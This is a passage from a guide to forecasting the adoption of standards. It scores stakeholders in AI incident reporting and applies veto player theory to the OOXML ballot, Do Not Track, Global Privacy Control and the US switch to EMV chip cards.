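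Influence over a standard's text is also different from influence over its use. Weiss and Sirbu studied the choices committees made, but whether a standard is used in practice also depends on people who never attend the committee. For those people, it helps to write down the source of their power before scoring their influence. Bryson suggests drawing a diagram for each stakeholder, with its sources of power below its name and its goals above. A regulator might have fines, a customer its contract and a newspaper its readers. If the analyst can't identify any source of power, the influence score should be low.

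### Two people, one table

Two coders should fill in the table separately, using the same evidence and written scales, and write a reason beside each score. If people score as a group from the start, the most confident person can sway the others.

Suppose one coder gives insurers an influence of 60 and the other gives them 20. Their notes show that the first assumed developers could not operate without insurance, while the second assumed developers could pay for most incidents themselves. The coders now know to look up how much cover the four companies buy and what it excludes. If they find the answer, they can agree on a score. Otherwise, they should keep the range of 20 to 60 and see later whether it changes the forecast, because averaging to 40 would hide the doubt.

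Two coders whose scores are within about 10 points of each other can take the average, because nobody can defend the difference between 55 and 60. Agreement doesn't prove that they are right, since both may have relied on the same misleading press release.

### A worked table for incident reporting

The table below is for the practised version of the question, whether the four developers will publish an account of at least 80 percent of their confirmed serious incidents within 60 days. The scores are rough judgements to illustrate the method, and a second coder would certainly change some of them.

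| Actor | Position | Influence | Attention | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers' executives and lawyers | 40: private reports carry less legal and commercial risk | 80: they approve or stop each account | 50%: incidents matter to them, but so do products and funding | 40 |
| Developers' safety and security staff | 70: they can learn from other companies' accounts, but some details help attackers | 20: they find and describe incidents, but rarely have the final say | 70%: incidents are a large part of their job | 14 |
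| State regulators and legislators | 55: SB 53 centres on reports to the state | 70: they can write duties and penalise firms | 40%: they have passed laws, but have many other duties | 28 |
| US federal government | 40: it has relied on voluntary promises for testing and audits | 90: a federal law could require publication or override state rules | 10%: incident reports are a small part of its AI policy | 9 |
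| Large business customers | 50: they want prompt warning, which need not be public | 60: they can make reporting a condition of a contract | 10%: price and performance usually come first | 6 |
| Insurers | 60: they need data on losses, and public accounts would supply some | 30: they can demand reports, but only from firms that want cover | 10%: AI developers are a small part of their business | 3 |
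| Auditors | 90: checking incident records would bring them work | 20: they can expose gaps, but developers hire them | 40%: they have other audits to sell | 8 |
| Campaigners and people harmed | 95: they want to know what happened and have someone check | 15: they depend on courts, officials or the press | 80%: this is a main concern for many of them | 12 |

The executives and lawyers have the largest weight, 40 out of 120, and they prefer something well short of publication. Campaigners hold the strictest position but have less than a third of the executives' weight. Widespread publication therefore looks difficult without pressure from elsewhere, though we can't yet tell from these weights who could block it.

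Customers are the actors to watch. Their influence is 60, but they give the issue so little attention that their weight is only 6. If a serious incident at a hospital raised their attention to 70 percent, their weight would rise to 42, slightly more than the executives'. That might not lead to publication, because customers' position is only 50 and private warnings may satisfy them. To predict that an incident would lead to public reports, a forecaster would need evidence that it would change what customers want as well as how much they care.

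Each level of adoption needs its own table because an actor's influence can differ between levels. The answer to the verified question is yes only if an auditor or a government agency signs a finding that no serious incident is missing, so auditors might score 50 for influence instead of 20. For the announced question, they might score close to zero, since a company can publish a policy without asking an auditor.

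### Common errors

A company can have several conflicting interests. Mitchell and colleagues draw on an older theory that describes organisations as coalitions of individuals and smaller groups with different demands. Even a single delegate to a standards committee has mixed loyalties, which *Why Standardization Efforts Fail* lists as professional pride, the employer's goals, the committee's rules, national interest and personal friendships. An engineer may therefore agree to a standard that the company's lawyers later refuse to apply.

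Splitting every company into departments would make the table unmanageable, so a split is worthwhile only when the parts want different things and each can affect the result. The parts' influence scores should add up to the company's. In the table, the developers' influence of 100 becomes 80 for executives and lawyers and 20 for safety staff. Giving each group 100 would double the developers' influence just because they occupy two rows. The same mistake occurs when an analyst gives full scores to both a trade association and the members who control it.

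Analysts also tend to leave out customers, insurers and auditors, because these groups seldom write the first draft of a standard or speak at its launch. Users are often too scattered and have too few technical staff to take much part in standards committees. The best way to avoid these omissions is to walk through an ordinary incident, as in the hospital example.

Fame is easy to mistake for influence. A celebrated scientist who signs an open letter may get more coverage than the official who drafts the reporting form, but the official may have more effect on what companies report. Still, Mitchell and colleagues count the ability to command media attention as a kind of power. To score it, the analyst should name the person the publicity would persuade and the decision that person would change. The scientist's letter deserves some points if it would persuade a senator to add a publication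 duty to a bill, but very few if it would only produce another week of headlines.

Finally, scores go out of date. Each one needs a date beside it, and the attention column, which changes fastest, needs checking most often.

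## Finding who can block a standard

Auditors have a weight of only 8 in the incident-reporting table, yet the "verified" question can't be answered yes unless an auditor or a government agency signs a finding. The method's third step is to look for blockers, because weights measure how hard an actor can push and don't show whose refusal is enough to stop a standard. An actor can block a standard by voting against the text or by never carrying it out.

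### Veto players and the winset

The political scientist George Tsebelis developed veto player theory to explain why some governments change their laws more easily than others. *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis* (Tsebelis, 2000) uses the example of American laws, where the veto players are the House, the Senate and the President, unless two thirds of each chamber can override the President. In the simplest version of the theory, each actor prefers whichever outcome is closer to its own position. The winset is the set of proposals that can beat the status quo.

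Suppose a standard for testing AI models can fall anywhere from 0 (no testing) to 10 (a government must approve the results before release). The status quo is 3. A developers' association prefers 5, a regulator prefers 8, and either can veto a change. Each accepts only a standard that is closer to its preference than the status quo is. The association therefore accepts anything between 3 and 7, and the regulator accepts anything above 3. Only standards between 3 and 7 satisfy both.

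In general, with the status quo at q, a veto player at a higher position v accepts anything between q and 2v − q. If all the veto players are above q, the winset runs from q to 2m − q, where m is the position of the veto player closest to q. Here the upper limit is 2 × 5 − 3 = 7. If one veto player is above q and another is below it, nothing can pass.

An extra veto player can reject a proposal the others accept but can't pass one they reject, so the winset either shrinks or stays the same. If a cloud computing company at 3.5 gains a veto, it accepts only results between 3 and 4, and the range falls from four points to one. If the company were at 6, it would accept anything up to 9, and its veto would change nothing. Tsebelis calls this absorption. A veto player positioned between two others adds no constraint, wherever the status quo is. Ten veto players between 5 and 8 are less of an obstacle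 than one at 3.5, so the number of vetoes is a poor guide to how hard it is to adopt a standard.

The agenda setter, whoever writes the proposal, gains by choosing among the standards that can pass. If the regulator writes the proposal and the association can only accept or reject it, the regulator proposes a standard just below 7. If the association writes it, it proposes 5, and the regulator accepts because 5 is better than 3. So who writes the draft changes the standard by almost two points. But if the company at 3.5 also has a veto, both would propose just under 4, and it no longer matters who writes the draft. Tsebelis (2002), in *Veto Players*, likewise argues that the agenda setter in a government matters less when fewer outcomes can replace the status quo.

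The idea is older than Tsebelis's work. Thomas Romer and Howard Rosenthal published an agenda-setter model in 1978, and a review from the Independent Institute criticizes his book for not crediting them.

The most publicly visible participant may not set the agenda. Tsebelis argues that Congress sets the agenda for American laws, even though presidents dominate public debate, because Congress writes the bill that the President must sign or veto. A company can also help draft the text, as Meta's chief executive did with the US safety pledge of 2026.

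A change in the status quo can matter as much as a change in someone's position. Suppose competition leads developers to cut their testing, and the status quo falls from 3 to 1. The company at 3.5 would now accept anything up to 6, so a standard at 5.5 could pass even though nobody's position has changed. The model also leaves out side payments, which may persuade a veto player to accept a result it dislikes.

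### How voting rules create vetoes

Most standards bodies vote, and under majority rule no single member has a veto. In a committee with members at 3.5, 5, 6, 8 and 9, and the status quo again at 3, any result up to 9 can pass if three votes are enough. The limit falls to 7 if the rules require four votes, and to 4, only slightly stricter than the status quo, if they require all five.

Tsebelis gives an example from Europe. National governments in the Council of Ministers used to decide unanimously in practice, so each had a veto. A 1987 treaty introduced qualified majority voting, and within five years the member states had passed hundreds of laws and completed the single market.

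Absences can also make a standard harder to pass. If a rule requires half of all members to vote yes and a third are absent, three quarters of those present must agree. If the rule counts only votes cast, abstaining doesn't make the standard harder to pass, so an opponent who abstains gives up a chance to block it.

### Microsoft's document format at ISO

Microsoft developed Office Open XML (OOXML) as the file format for Word, Excel and PowerPoint. It gave the format to Ecma International, an industry association, which published it as a standard and in December 2006 submitted it to ISO and IEC's joint committee on information technology. Ecma used a fast-track procedure that lets an outside body put a finished standard to an international ballot. Ecma, backed by Microsoft, was the agenda setter because national standards bodies had to judge a text of about 6,000 pages that others had written.

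Each country has one vote, and a draft must pass two tests:

- **The two-thirds test.** At least two thirds of the votes from participating members must be in favour. These are the countries that have signed up to take an active part in the committee.
- **The one-quarter test.** No more than a quarter of the votes from all countries may be against.

Abstentions do not count in either test. The ISO/IEC (2026) rules keep both tests and also exclude votes against a draft that come without technical comments. European AI standards go through a different process, with weighted national votes and further approval steps.

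| | September 2007 | March 2008 |
|---|---|---|
| Participating members: yes, no, abstain | 17, 15, 9 | 24, 8, 9 |
| Share in favour (at least 66.7% needed) | 53% | 75% |
| All countries: yes, no, abstain | 51, 18, 18 | 61, 10, 16 |
| Share against (at most 25% allowed) | 26% | 14% |

The 2007 ballot failed both tests, according to an ISO release preserved in Cover Pages' *Vote Closes on Draft ISO/IEC DIS 29500 Standard* (2007). The draft fell five votes short on the two-thirds test and failed the one-quarter test by a single negative vote. Microsoft's press release said that 74 percent of qualified votes supported the format. That was correct for all countries together (51 of 69), but the release omitted the result for participating members, which was 17 of 32, or 53 percent. The standards lawyer Andy Updegrove complained in *Microsoft Fails to Gain Approval for OOXML* (2007) that some journalists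 had taken the release at face value.

The procedure continued after the ballot failed. Countries had sent in 3,500 comments, and ISO (2008) reports that removing duplicates reduced these to just over 1,000 separate issues. Delegates met in Geneva for five days in February 2008 to settle them, and countries then had 30 days to change their votes. Effi (2008), a Finnish digital rights group, tabulated the changes. Of the fifteen participating members that had voted no, seven switched to yes and one abstained. Three that had abstained also switched to yes. Of those that had voted yes, one switched to no and two abstained.

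The draft finished with 75 percent support, but it would have failed if three of its 24 supporters had voted no, because 21 votes out of 32 is only 65.6 percent. A forecaster would have done better to watch the few countries that might switch than to track total support.

The vote counts alone don't show whether persuasion or pressure caused the changes. ISO attributed them to the issues that delegates had resolved, while critics attributed them to lobbying. A campaign group that Effi quotes accused Microsoft of stuffing committees and getting ministers to intervene. Effi also found that countries with more perceived corruption were more likely to vote yes in 2007, but it found no significant link in 2008.

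### The dispute over new members

Countries could become participating members shortly before the ballot, and membership rose from 30 to 41 in about six months. In Computerworld's *Critics*, Updegrove called this "the most egregious, and far-reaching, example of playing the system" by a single company. Of the eleven new members, nine voted yes in 2007, one voted no and one abstained. Without them, the vote would have been 8 in favour and 14 against, so they narrowed the defeat but did not prevent it.

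The newcomers did not decide the 2008 vote either. The country list in BetaNews' *ISO certifies MS Office Open XML, just barely, with 75% approval* (2008) shows eight of them in favour, two against and one abstaining. Without those eleven, the format would still have passed by 16 votes to 6.

That sum doesn't show how each country reached its vote, which companies and other groups usually decide in a committee. According to BetaNews' *Swedish Standards Vote on OOXML Declared Invalid, SIS to Abstain* (2007), 23 organisations joined the Swedish body shortly before its vote, some only the day before. A Microsoft employee had emailed two partner companies, asking them to join and mentioning marketing activities and extra support. Microsoft's *Open XML*, a blog post by its director of corporate standards, says that the employee retracted the offer within hours and that it did not affect the vote.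 It adds that IBM was recruiting opponents and that the rules allowed late joining. The Swedish body annulled its yes vote on procedural grounds and abstained.

In 2008, Norway's technical committee protested against its own country's yes vote. Annulling that vote would have left 23 yes votes out of 31, still enough to pass. Brazil, India, South Africa and Venezuela appealed against the result. *ISO and IEC Reject OOXML Appeals* (2008) explains that an appeal needed support from two thirds of the members of two technical boards to go further. None of the appeals got that support, so the supermajority rule that had protected the status quo in 2007 now protected the approval.

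The new members later created another kind of blockage. The subcommittee for document formats needed at least half of its participating members to vote before a ballot counted, so countries could block a standard by not voting, even if they had no objection to it. Updegrove reports in *Name’n and Shame’n Where the Credit is Due* that eight of eleven recently upgraded countries did not vote in a later ballot, and that the subcommittee's other work had stalled. Rick Jelliffe, a specialist in document standards, replied that many older members had not voted either.

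Microsoft could put the approved format into its own software, which millions of people already used. Many sponsors of safety standards lack this advantage because they need other companies to implement the standards.

### Do Not Track and the implementation veto

Do Not Track was a browser setting that sent websites a signal that the user did not want companies to track them across sites. In September 2011 the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), the web's main standards body, set up a working group to standardise it. infoDOCKET's *W3C Announces First Draft of Standard for Online Privacy* (2011) lists browser makers, publishers, advertisers and search engines among the participants. The group wrote one document on how browsers should send the signal and another on what websites should do when they received it.

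Sending the signal was easy, and browser makers started doing it before the standard was ready. According to LWN, Internet Explorer added support in March 2011, Safari in April 2011 and Chrome in November 2012. Obeying the signal was expensive for websites that sold targeted advertising, so the second document had the same free-rider problem as a safety standard.

Privacy advocates wanted websites to stop collecting data about users who sent the signal. Advertisers were more willing to stop showing those users targeted adverts than to stop collecting their data, which they also used for things like market research. Many publishers depended on advertising revenue, and the University of Oxford (2020) notes that an outright ban on tracking would have devastated their business models. Chapell, in *‘Do Not Track’*, argued that the proposal would be great for Google and Facebook. Such large companies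 learn a lot from what people do on their own sites, so a rule about tracking between sites could hurt their smaller rivals more.

In early 2012 the Digital Advertising Alliance, a coalition of American advertising groups, offered to honour the signal when users had chosen it themselves. Microsoft then announced that Internet Explorer 10 would send it by default. Advertisers replied that a default expressed Microsoft's choice and not the user's, and refused to honour it. (Users who never open the settings haven't chosen to accept tracking either, but the advertisers' offer depended on few people sending the signal.)

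A hypothetical website shows why the default mattered so much. It has 100 visitors and earns 3 from each one it tracks and 1 from each one it doesn't, so tracking everybody brings in 300. If ten visitors turn the signal on, honouring it costs 20, or 7 percent of revenue. If a browser that 40 visitors use sends it automatically, the cost is 80, or 27 percent. An owner who expects ignoring the signal to cost 50 in lost goodwill would honour it in the first case but not the second. One browser maker could therefore break the bargain by changing its default setting, even if the standard stayed the same.

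The Digital Advertising Alliance left the W3C's Do Not Track group in September 2013. Consumer Watchdog's *Web Standards Group Plans To Continue Do-Not-Track Effort* reports that W3C's chief executive promised to carry on "with renewed momentum", while Peter Swire, who had just stepped down as co-chair, expressed doubt. Consumer Watchdog found that, in a poll of the group, some privacy advocates and some advertisers wanted to stop, while Microsoft wanted to continue.

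W3C kept drafting. Its *Do Not Track and the GDPR* (2018) records that the document on sending the Do Not Track signal became a Candidate Recommendation, a late stage in W3C's process, in August 2015. By 2018 all the major browsers could send the signal. But W3C's *Tracking Compliance and Scope* (2019) only set out practices that a website "may claim adherence" to, so websites could still ignore the signal.

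W3C closed the group on 17 January 2019 without a finished standard. The closing notice (Jia, 2019) gives the reason as "adoption has not proceeded". W3C's *Tracking Preference Expression (DNT)*, the final version of the document on sending the signal, adds that there was no sign of planned support. Apple removed the setting from Safari the following month.

After the advertisers left the working group, they and the websites could still defeat the standard by not implementing it, just as many American shops went years without accepting chip cards. A forecaster who followed only the working group might have missed this and expected the exit to help, since it removed the main opponents.

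A formal veto is all or nothing, while an implementation veto depends on an actor's share of the activity. One small website could not have sunk Do Not Track, but large advertising networks could. The incident-reporting questions have vetoes of this kind:

- **Announced:** at least three of the four developers must promise to publish, so any two can block a yes.
- **Practised:** the four must publish accounts of 80 percent of their incidents, so a developer with more than a fifth of the incidents can block it alone.
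- **Verified:** an outsider must check at least two developers, so any three can block it by refusing access to their records, unless a law forces them to open up.

### How much difference did the law make to Global Privacy Control?

Global Privacy Control is a later browser signal with a similar design. A coalition of privacy advocates, academics and companies developed it, according to Didomi, which sells privacy software. The signal tells websites not to sell or share the user's personal information, which Californians have a legal right to demand. A website that ignores it can face a penalty, whereas one that ignored Do Not Track usually risked only its reputation. Mondaq lists eleven states, including California, Colorado and Texas, that require businesses to honour such signals.

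The legal duty did not produce full compliance. Goodwin's *Multistate Privacy Enforcement Sweep Puts Global Privacy Control in the Spotlight* (2025) describes an investigation by regulators in California, Colorado and Connecticut, and a multimillion-dollar settlement over opt-out tools that did not work. Paul, Weiss (2026) count more than $4.22 million in privacy penalties in California in the first quarter of 2026, although these also covered other failings, such as inaccurate privacy notices. Many firms follow Global Privacy Control, but it is not yet a norm, because regulators were still finding violations years after the duty began.

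Two earlier laws suggest that a privacy law is not enough unless it requires websites to honor the signal itself. In 2013 California required websites to disclose how they responded to Do Not Track but let them ignore it, and the signal still failed. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation, a much stricter law, took effect in May 2018. W3C extended the working group's mandate so that it could discuss how to manage consent under the new rules, but closed the group eight months later, so this was a short trial.

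Apart from its legal backing, Global Privacy Control also differs from Do Not Track in requiring less of websites, which can obey it and still use data about what visitors do on their own pages. That lighter burden might have won it more voluntary support than Do Not Track even without a law. Its designers could also learn from the earlier failure. A fairer test would compare how the same websites treat visitors from states that legally require compliance and visitors from states that don't. If they honoured the signal only where they had to, the law would explain nearly all of the compliance.

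The law is probably the main reason websites can no longer openly ignore the signal. It explains less about how many websites obey the signal properly, because that also depends on the cost of complying and the chance of getting caught.

Legislation adds other people who can block a standard. TrueVault reports that California's governor vetoed a bill requiring browsers to offer an opt-out signal, then signed a similar one in October 2025. Browser makers must include the setting from January 2027, so they will no longer be able to block the signal by declining to implement it. The state's privacy regulator has also voted to start writing rules that name Global Privacy Control as a valid signal, according to Alston & Bird (2026). Do Not Track had support from browsers but not from websites, and California has had to impose requirements on both.

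### A checklist for finding hidden vetoes

- **How many votes would block the text?** Work out the number under the exact rule, then name the actors who could supply it. Check which edition applies, since ISO (2026) announced that a single new rulebook would replace several older ones from 5 October 2026.
- **Who can join before the vote?** Look at the national committees as well as the international one.
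- **Can people block it by staying away?** Find out whether the body needs a minimum turnout and how it treats abstentions.
- **Who decides that a draft is ready?** At ISO and IEC the committee's leadership judges whether there is consensus. The rules say that sustained opposition is not a veto, but a cautious chair can still let it hold up a draft.
- **Does the standard need something that one actor owns?** ISO and IEC normally can't publish a standard that depends on a known patent until its holder has made a statement about licensing. For an AI standard, the missing item might also be access to a model or its records.
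- **Who can overturn a yes?** Include appeal boards, courts, and governors who can veto a bill.
- **Who has to do the work?** List everyone who must change a product, pay for a test or hand over data, and ask what happens to them if they don't.
- **Who controls the default settings?** A default can multiply the cost of a standard for somebody else.
- **Who could walk out and carry on as before?** If that actor's cooperation is necessary, its departure is bad news for adoption even when it makes drafting easier.
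- **Who gains from delay?** An actor that likes the status quo can ask for another round of comments and never has to vote no.
- **Which vetoes change nothing?** Cross out any veto player positioned between two others, and spend the time on the one closest to the status quo.

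## Working out who pays, with cases from payment security

Do Not Track failed because websites lost advertising revenue by obeying the signal and almost nothing by ignoring it. The method's fourth step is to make this comparison for every actor and then ask who could change the result. Payment cards are a good case for learning this step because banks and shops keep detailed records of fraud, and the industry has tried several ways of getting people to adopt security standards.

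### Who bears the loss when a thief pays by card

Suppose someone buys shoes with a card from their bank, which the industry calls the issuer. The shop, or merchant, sends the card details to its own bank. A network such as Visa or Mastercard carries the request to the issuer, which approves it, and the money comes back the same way, minus fees. The network's power comes from its rules, which banks accept by contract and pass on to their merchants.

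If the buyer was a thief, the real cardholder complains to the issuer and normally gets the $80 back. The issuer then either absorbs the loss or starts a chargeback, which takes the money back from the merchant. Before October 2015, American issuers generally paid for fraud in shops, and merchants paid for fraud online, where nobody could inspect the card. *The EMV Chip Card Transition* (Figliola, 2016) puts the overall split at about 60 percent for issuers and 40 percent for retailers.

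A party that looks only at its own money will adopt a security standard when

c < (L₀ − L₁) + g

Here c is the yearly cost of adopting, L₀ is the fraud loss the party bears without the standard, L₁ is the loss it bears with it, and g is any other gain, such as quicker payment. A standard can save the whole system far more than it costs and still fail if the party that has to buy the equipment doesn't bear the fraud losses.

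The switch to chip cards had this problem in the United States. A magnetic stripe gives the same data every time, so a thief who copies it can make a working card. A chip produces new data for each payment, which makes a counterfeit much harder to use. Most estimates that Figliola collected put the cost of switching at $6 billion to $8 billion, with merchants likely to pay 75 percent of it. The main saving was on counterfeit fraud in shops, and card issuers bore those losses, so merchants had good reason to keep their old terminals.

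Someone who wants the standard adopted can reduce c, for example with a subsidy, or increase g. The card networks could also raise L₀ for merchants by rewriting their own rules.

### Why the United States switched last

The chip standard is called EMV, after Europay, Mastercard and Visa, which developed it in the 1990s. Britain began switching in 2002 and had nearly finished by 2006, while Canada started in 2008. The United States was the last major market to switch. *The U.S. Migration to EMV* (Alter and Neumann, 2015) attributes this mainly to the cost of replacing about 1.2 billion cards and 12 million terminals. Fraud took only about $10 of every $10,000 spent. Banks and networks treated it as a cost of doing business, and no government ordered them to change.

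The pressure grew as other countries switched, because thieves could copy stripe data from European cards and use the counterfeits in America. By 2012 the United States had about half of the world's card fraud losses but only a quarter of its card payments. Its share of losses had been about half since 2003, though, so fraud from abroad can't be the whole explanation.

Visa announced its plan for chip cards in August 2011, and Mastercard followed in January 2012. American Express and Discover also announced plans in 2012. All four set a liability shift for 1 October 2015. From that day, the party with the weaker technology would pay for counterfeit fraud, though nobody had to adopt chips. U.S. Payments Forum's *Understanding Fraud Liability for EMV Contact and Contactless Transactions in the U.S* (2019) adds that the issuer bears the loss if both parties' technology is equal.

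If the bank had issued a chip card and the shop could only swipe it, the shop paid for counterfeit fraud. In every other case the bank still paid, although little of this fraud remained once both sides used chips. A bank could therefore shift losses to shops without chip readers by sending its customers chip cards. Each chip card cost $1 to $4 to make, compared with 25 to 50 cents for a striped card, and added to the pressure on these shops.

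### What went wrong after the deadline

Alter and Neumann cite a survey in which a third of small businesses had never heard of EMV. A year after the deadline, *Chip-Card Changeover Slowed by Retail, Certification Delays* (Lemos, 2016) reported that 80 percent of credit cards had chips, but only 44 percent of merchants had chip terminals and 29 percent were using them.

Much of the gap between 44 and 29 percent came from a queue for the certification a new terminal needed before it could read chips. According to Digital Transactions' *EMV at 10*, certification might take three or four weeks for a simple terminal, but it was taking four to six months for larger systems that combine one firm's software with another's hardware. Mid-sized merchants suffered most. While waiting, a merchant still paid for the fraud even though it had already bought the equipment.

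Visa eventually limited the counterfeit losses that banks could pass on to shops. From July 2016 banks could no longer charge back counterfeit payments below $25, and from October 2016 they had to absorb the loss after ten fraudulent payments on one account. Both limits lasted until April 2018. They were fairer to shops still waiting in the queue, but they reduced the incentive for everyone else.

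Debit cards had a separate problem because federal rules required each card to work on at least two unaffiliated networks, but Visa and Mastercard owned the chip technology. The smaller debit networks feared losing business, and the two sides only began signing licensing agreements in February 2014. Retailers were also fighting the Federal Reserve in court over debit fees, and Figliola estimates that card issuers lost more than three years of planning time to that case and the other disputes.

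#### The argument over PINs

A chip stops a thief from copying a card but not from using a stolen one, so most other countries also required a PIN. American retailers wanted PINs too, and nine attorneys general asked the industry to adopt them, but most banks chose signatures. Alter and Neumann give a likely reason: the average card user held 3.7 credit cards, and few banks wanted theirs to be the only one in the wallet that needed a PIN.

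The liability rules were also weaker for PINs. All the main networks shifted the cost of counterfeit fraud, but Visa, the largest, did not shift the cost of fraud on lost and stolen cards. In 2022, 87.5 percent of in-person card payments used a chip and only 29.1 percent used a chip and a PIN, according to the Federal Reserve's *National Payment Volumes, Detailed Data, NPIPS (CY 2021 and 2022)* (2024). A forecaster should treat the chip and the PIN as two standards, because different parties had reason to resist each.

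#### The lawsuits

In March 2016 a Florida supermarket company and other small retailers sued the card networks and several large banks, claiming they had conspired to move billions of dollars of fraud losses onto merchants. The networks replied that each had its own reasons to encourage chips and that a single date was less confusing, according to a Kansas City Fed briefing on the lawsuits. Walmart and Kroger each sued Visa, and Home Depot sued both Visa and Mastercard, in disputes over PINs.

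The small retailers' case lasted a decade, though the claims against the banks ended early. According to the Nilson Report's *Merchants Settle with Visa and Mastercard*, the court concluded that the merchants had no direct evidence of collusion but let the case continue. *Credit Card Chip Settlement*, by the merchants' lawyers at Robbins LLP, records that the four networks settled for $231.7 million without admitting wrongdoing and that a judge gave final approval in April 2026. The liability rule remains in force, according to American Banker's *Visa, Mastercard settle merchant suit for nearly $200M*. The settlement was about 2 percent of the $10.5 billion that Digital Transactions estimates the industry spent on compliance in 2015, so the networks paid fairly little for acting together.

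#### The exception for fuel pumps

Fuel pumps are expensive to upgrade, so the networks gave station owners until October 2017, then until October 2020 and finally, because of the pandemic, until April 2021. The delay provides a rough test of whether the liability shift mattered. In the year after October 2015, chips accounted for 1 percent of in-person card spending at petrol stations, compared with 46 percent at grocery, food and drug stores. This comparison exaggerates the effect of the liability shift, since pumps were also harder to convert.

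### One merchant's break-even

The chargeback data come from *The Initial Effects of EMV Migration on Chargebacks in the United States* (Hayashi, Markiewicz and Minhas, 2018), which compares the year ending in September 2014 with the year beginning in October 2015. It uses records from payment processors that handled roughly 20 to 30 percent of the relevant card transactions. It measures losses in basis points, and one basis point is $1 lost for every $10,000 of sales.

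Merchants' losses from in-person fraud rose from 1.02 to 6.88 basis points. In the second year they lost 9.24 basis points on swiped payments and 0.02 on chip payments. The overall rate of fraud on swiped cards had not risen, so most of the increase was fraud that banks used to pay for.

Suppose a food shop with $1 million a year in card sales at the till needs two chip terminals at $500 each, and pays another $500 for installation and certification. If the equipment lasts five years, it costs $300 a year. These costs are illustrative, though $500 is within the $200 to $1,000 range that Alter and Neumann give for a terminal.

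Before the shift, grocery stores lost 0.51 basis points to in-person fraud, which is $51 a year for this shop. Even if chips prevented all of it, the terminals would be worth less than $300 to the shop. After the shift, swiping costs the shop 12.56 basis points, or $1,256 a year, while using chips costs it about $1. Switching to chips therefore saves the shop $1,255 a year, and it recovers the $1,500 it spent on terminals in about 14 months.

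The table repeats the calculation for other merchants with the same equipment. The break-even is the yearly card sales at which a merchant recovers the cost of the terminals.

| Type of merchant | Loss on swiped payments (basis points) | Yearly loss on $1 million | Break-even sales | Chip share in the first year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Department, big-box and clothing stores | 25.43 | $2,543 | $120,000 | 32% |
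| Grocery, food and drug stores | 12.56 | $1,256 | $240,000 | 46% |
| Airlines, hotels and car rental | 8.96 | $896 | $330,000 | 18% |
| Restaurants and bars | 2.99 | $299 | $1,000,000 | 13% |

A restaurant with $1 million in sales would spend $300 to save $299, so it has no reason to hurry. Restaurants did have the lowest chip share of the four groups. But grocery stores had a higher share than department stores despite lower losses, so the size of the loss doesn't fully explain the differences. Large chains may have got through the certification queue sooner.

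For merchants with the smallest sales, the cost of accepting chip cards could clearly outweigh the savings. One payments executive told Lemos that a convenience store with an average sale of $6 saw little need to fight chargebacks. After Visa stopped chargebacks below $25, such a store risked almost no losses on Visa cards by going without chips. Forecasters who use an industry's average loss will miss these stores, which are the last to adopt.

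A shop's costs and benefits from adopting chip terminals also change as other shops adopt them. When one household fits a smoke alarm, its neighbours become safer and have less reason to buy their own. A chip terminal can have the opposite effect, because it sends thieves to shops that still swipe cards. Petrol stations' fraud losses rose from 1.31 to 5.29 basis points after October 2015, even though the liability rule had not changed for them. Hayashi and colleagues suggest that criminals were exploiting magnetic stripes while they still could. If so, waiting for other shops to adopt first would have become increasingly expensive.

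### Ten years of adoption

EMVCo, the company six card networks use to manage the standard, publishes the share of in-person payments in which a chip terminal reads a chip card. Its first two figures below come from Stewart's *EMV Accounts for More Than Half of Major-Brand U.S. Cards*. Those for 2017 and 2018 come from Digital Transactions' *Chip Cards Make Gains, but the U.S. Still Lags*, and the 2019 figure comes from Digital Transactions' *The U.S. EMV Chip Card Count Surpasses 1 Billion*. The 2022 figure comes from the Federal Reserve and may not be exactly comparable. The last figure comes from *EMV at 10*.

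| Year | Share of US in-person card payments using a chip |
|---|---|
| 2015 | 2.0% |
| 2016 | 18.6% |
| 2017 | 41.2% |
| 2018 | 53.5% |
| 2019 | 63% |
| 2022 | 87.5% |
| 2024 | 93.5% |

Chips took seven years from Visa's announcement to reach half of payments. A forecasting question that closed at the end of 2016 would have made the liability shift look like a failure, though the result would have depended on what the question counted. At that point, 52 percent of cards had chips and 44 percent of merchants had chip terminals, but fewer than 19 percent of payments used both.

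The liability rule accounts for only part of the later figures. New terminals also accepted contactless payments, which became popular during the pandemic, so g rose as well as L₀. Some merchants had to replace worn-out terminals anyway, and by then the replacements normally read chips.

### Did fraud fall?

A payments adviser quoted in *EMV at 10* credits the shift with the "rapid near-elimination of counterfeit card fraud". The Kansas City Fed's research is much less encouraging. *Did Card-Present Fraud Rates Decline in the United States After the Migration* (Hayashi, 2025) separates debit payments by network type. Dual-message networks, such as Visa's and Mastercard's main ones, approve and settle a payment in two steps. Single-message networks do both at once and have traditionally relied on PINs.

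In the Kansas City Fed (2025) figures, counterfeit fraud on single-message networks rose from 3.2 basis points in 2015 to 4.4 in 2017, then fell to 1.7 in 2021. On dual-message networks, counterfeit fraud did not fall, and fraud with lost and stolen cards increased. Counterfeit fraud persisted partly because chip cards still carried a magnetic stripe, which criminals could copy and use wherever a terminal would accept it.

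Hayashi (2026), in *New Data on Card-Present and Card-Not-Present Fraud Rates*, found that in-person debit fraud fell on dual-message networks and rose on single-message ones between 2021 and 2023. These figures exclude credit cards, so they don't show what happened to card fraud as a whole, but they do show that counterfeiting didn't disappear once chips became normal.

Some fraud may have moved online, where a chip gives no protection. In Britain, counterfeit fraud fell by 56 percent between 2005 and 2013, but fraud on remote purchases rose by 79 percent between 2005 and 2008. The Federal Reserve (2018) reports that in-person fraud in the United States fell from $3.7 billion in 2015 to $2.9 billion in 2016, while remote fraud rose from $3.4 billion to $4.6 billion. People were also shopping online more, which would raise total fraud even if each purchase were no riskier. For debit cards,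 a May 2025 briefing from the Kansas City Fed found no significant rise in the online fraud rate right after the switch to chip cards, perhaps because criminals could still make money in shops.

PaymentsJournal's *Merchants Are Bearing the Burden of Debit Card Fraud* reports that banks' share of debit fraud losses fell from 59.8 percent in 2011 to 28.3 percent in 2023. Merchants bore 49.9 percent in 2023, which leaves about 22 percent for cardholders, who had no vote on the rule. Growth in online shopping explains part of the change, because merchants usually pay for online fraud. Still, the liability shift did more to move losses away from banks than to reduce them. Someone who correctly predicted that chip cards would be widely used could easily have been wrong about their effect on fraud.

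### SET, the standard that shoppers had no reason to install

The card networks had tried to secure online payments long before the American chip deadline. In 1996 Visa and Mastercard, which had been backing rival designs, agreed on a joint standard called Secure Electronic Transaction, or SET. Each shopper would install wallet software and obtain a digital certificate, a file used to verify their identity. The software would encrypt the card number so that the bank could read it but the shop could not, and thieves who broke into the shop's computers would find no card numbers to steal.

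SET was clearly better security for payments than its competitor, SSL, the encryption that Netscape had built into its web browser. SSL hid the card number on its way to the shop, but the shop could then read and store it. SSL also didn't verify that the shopper owned the card.

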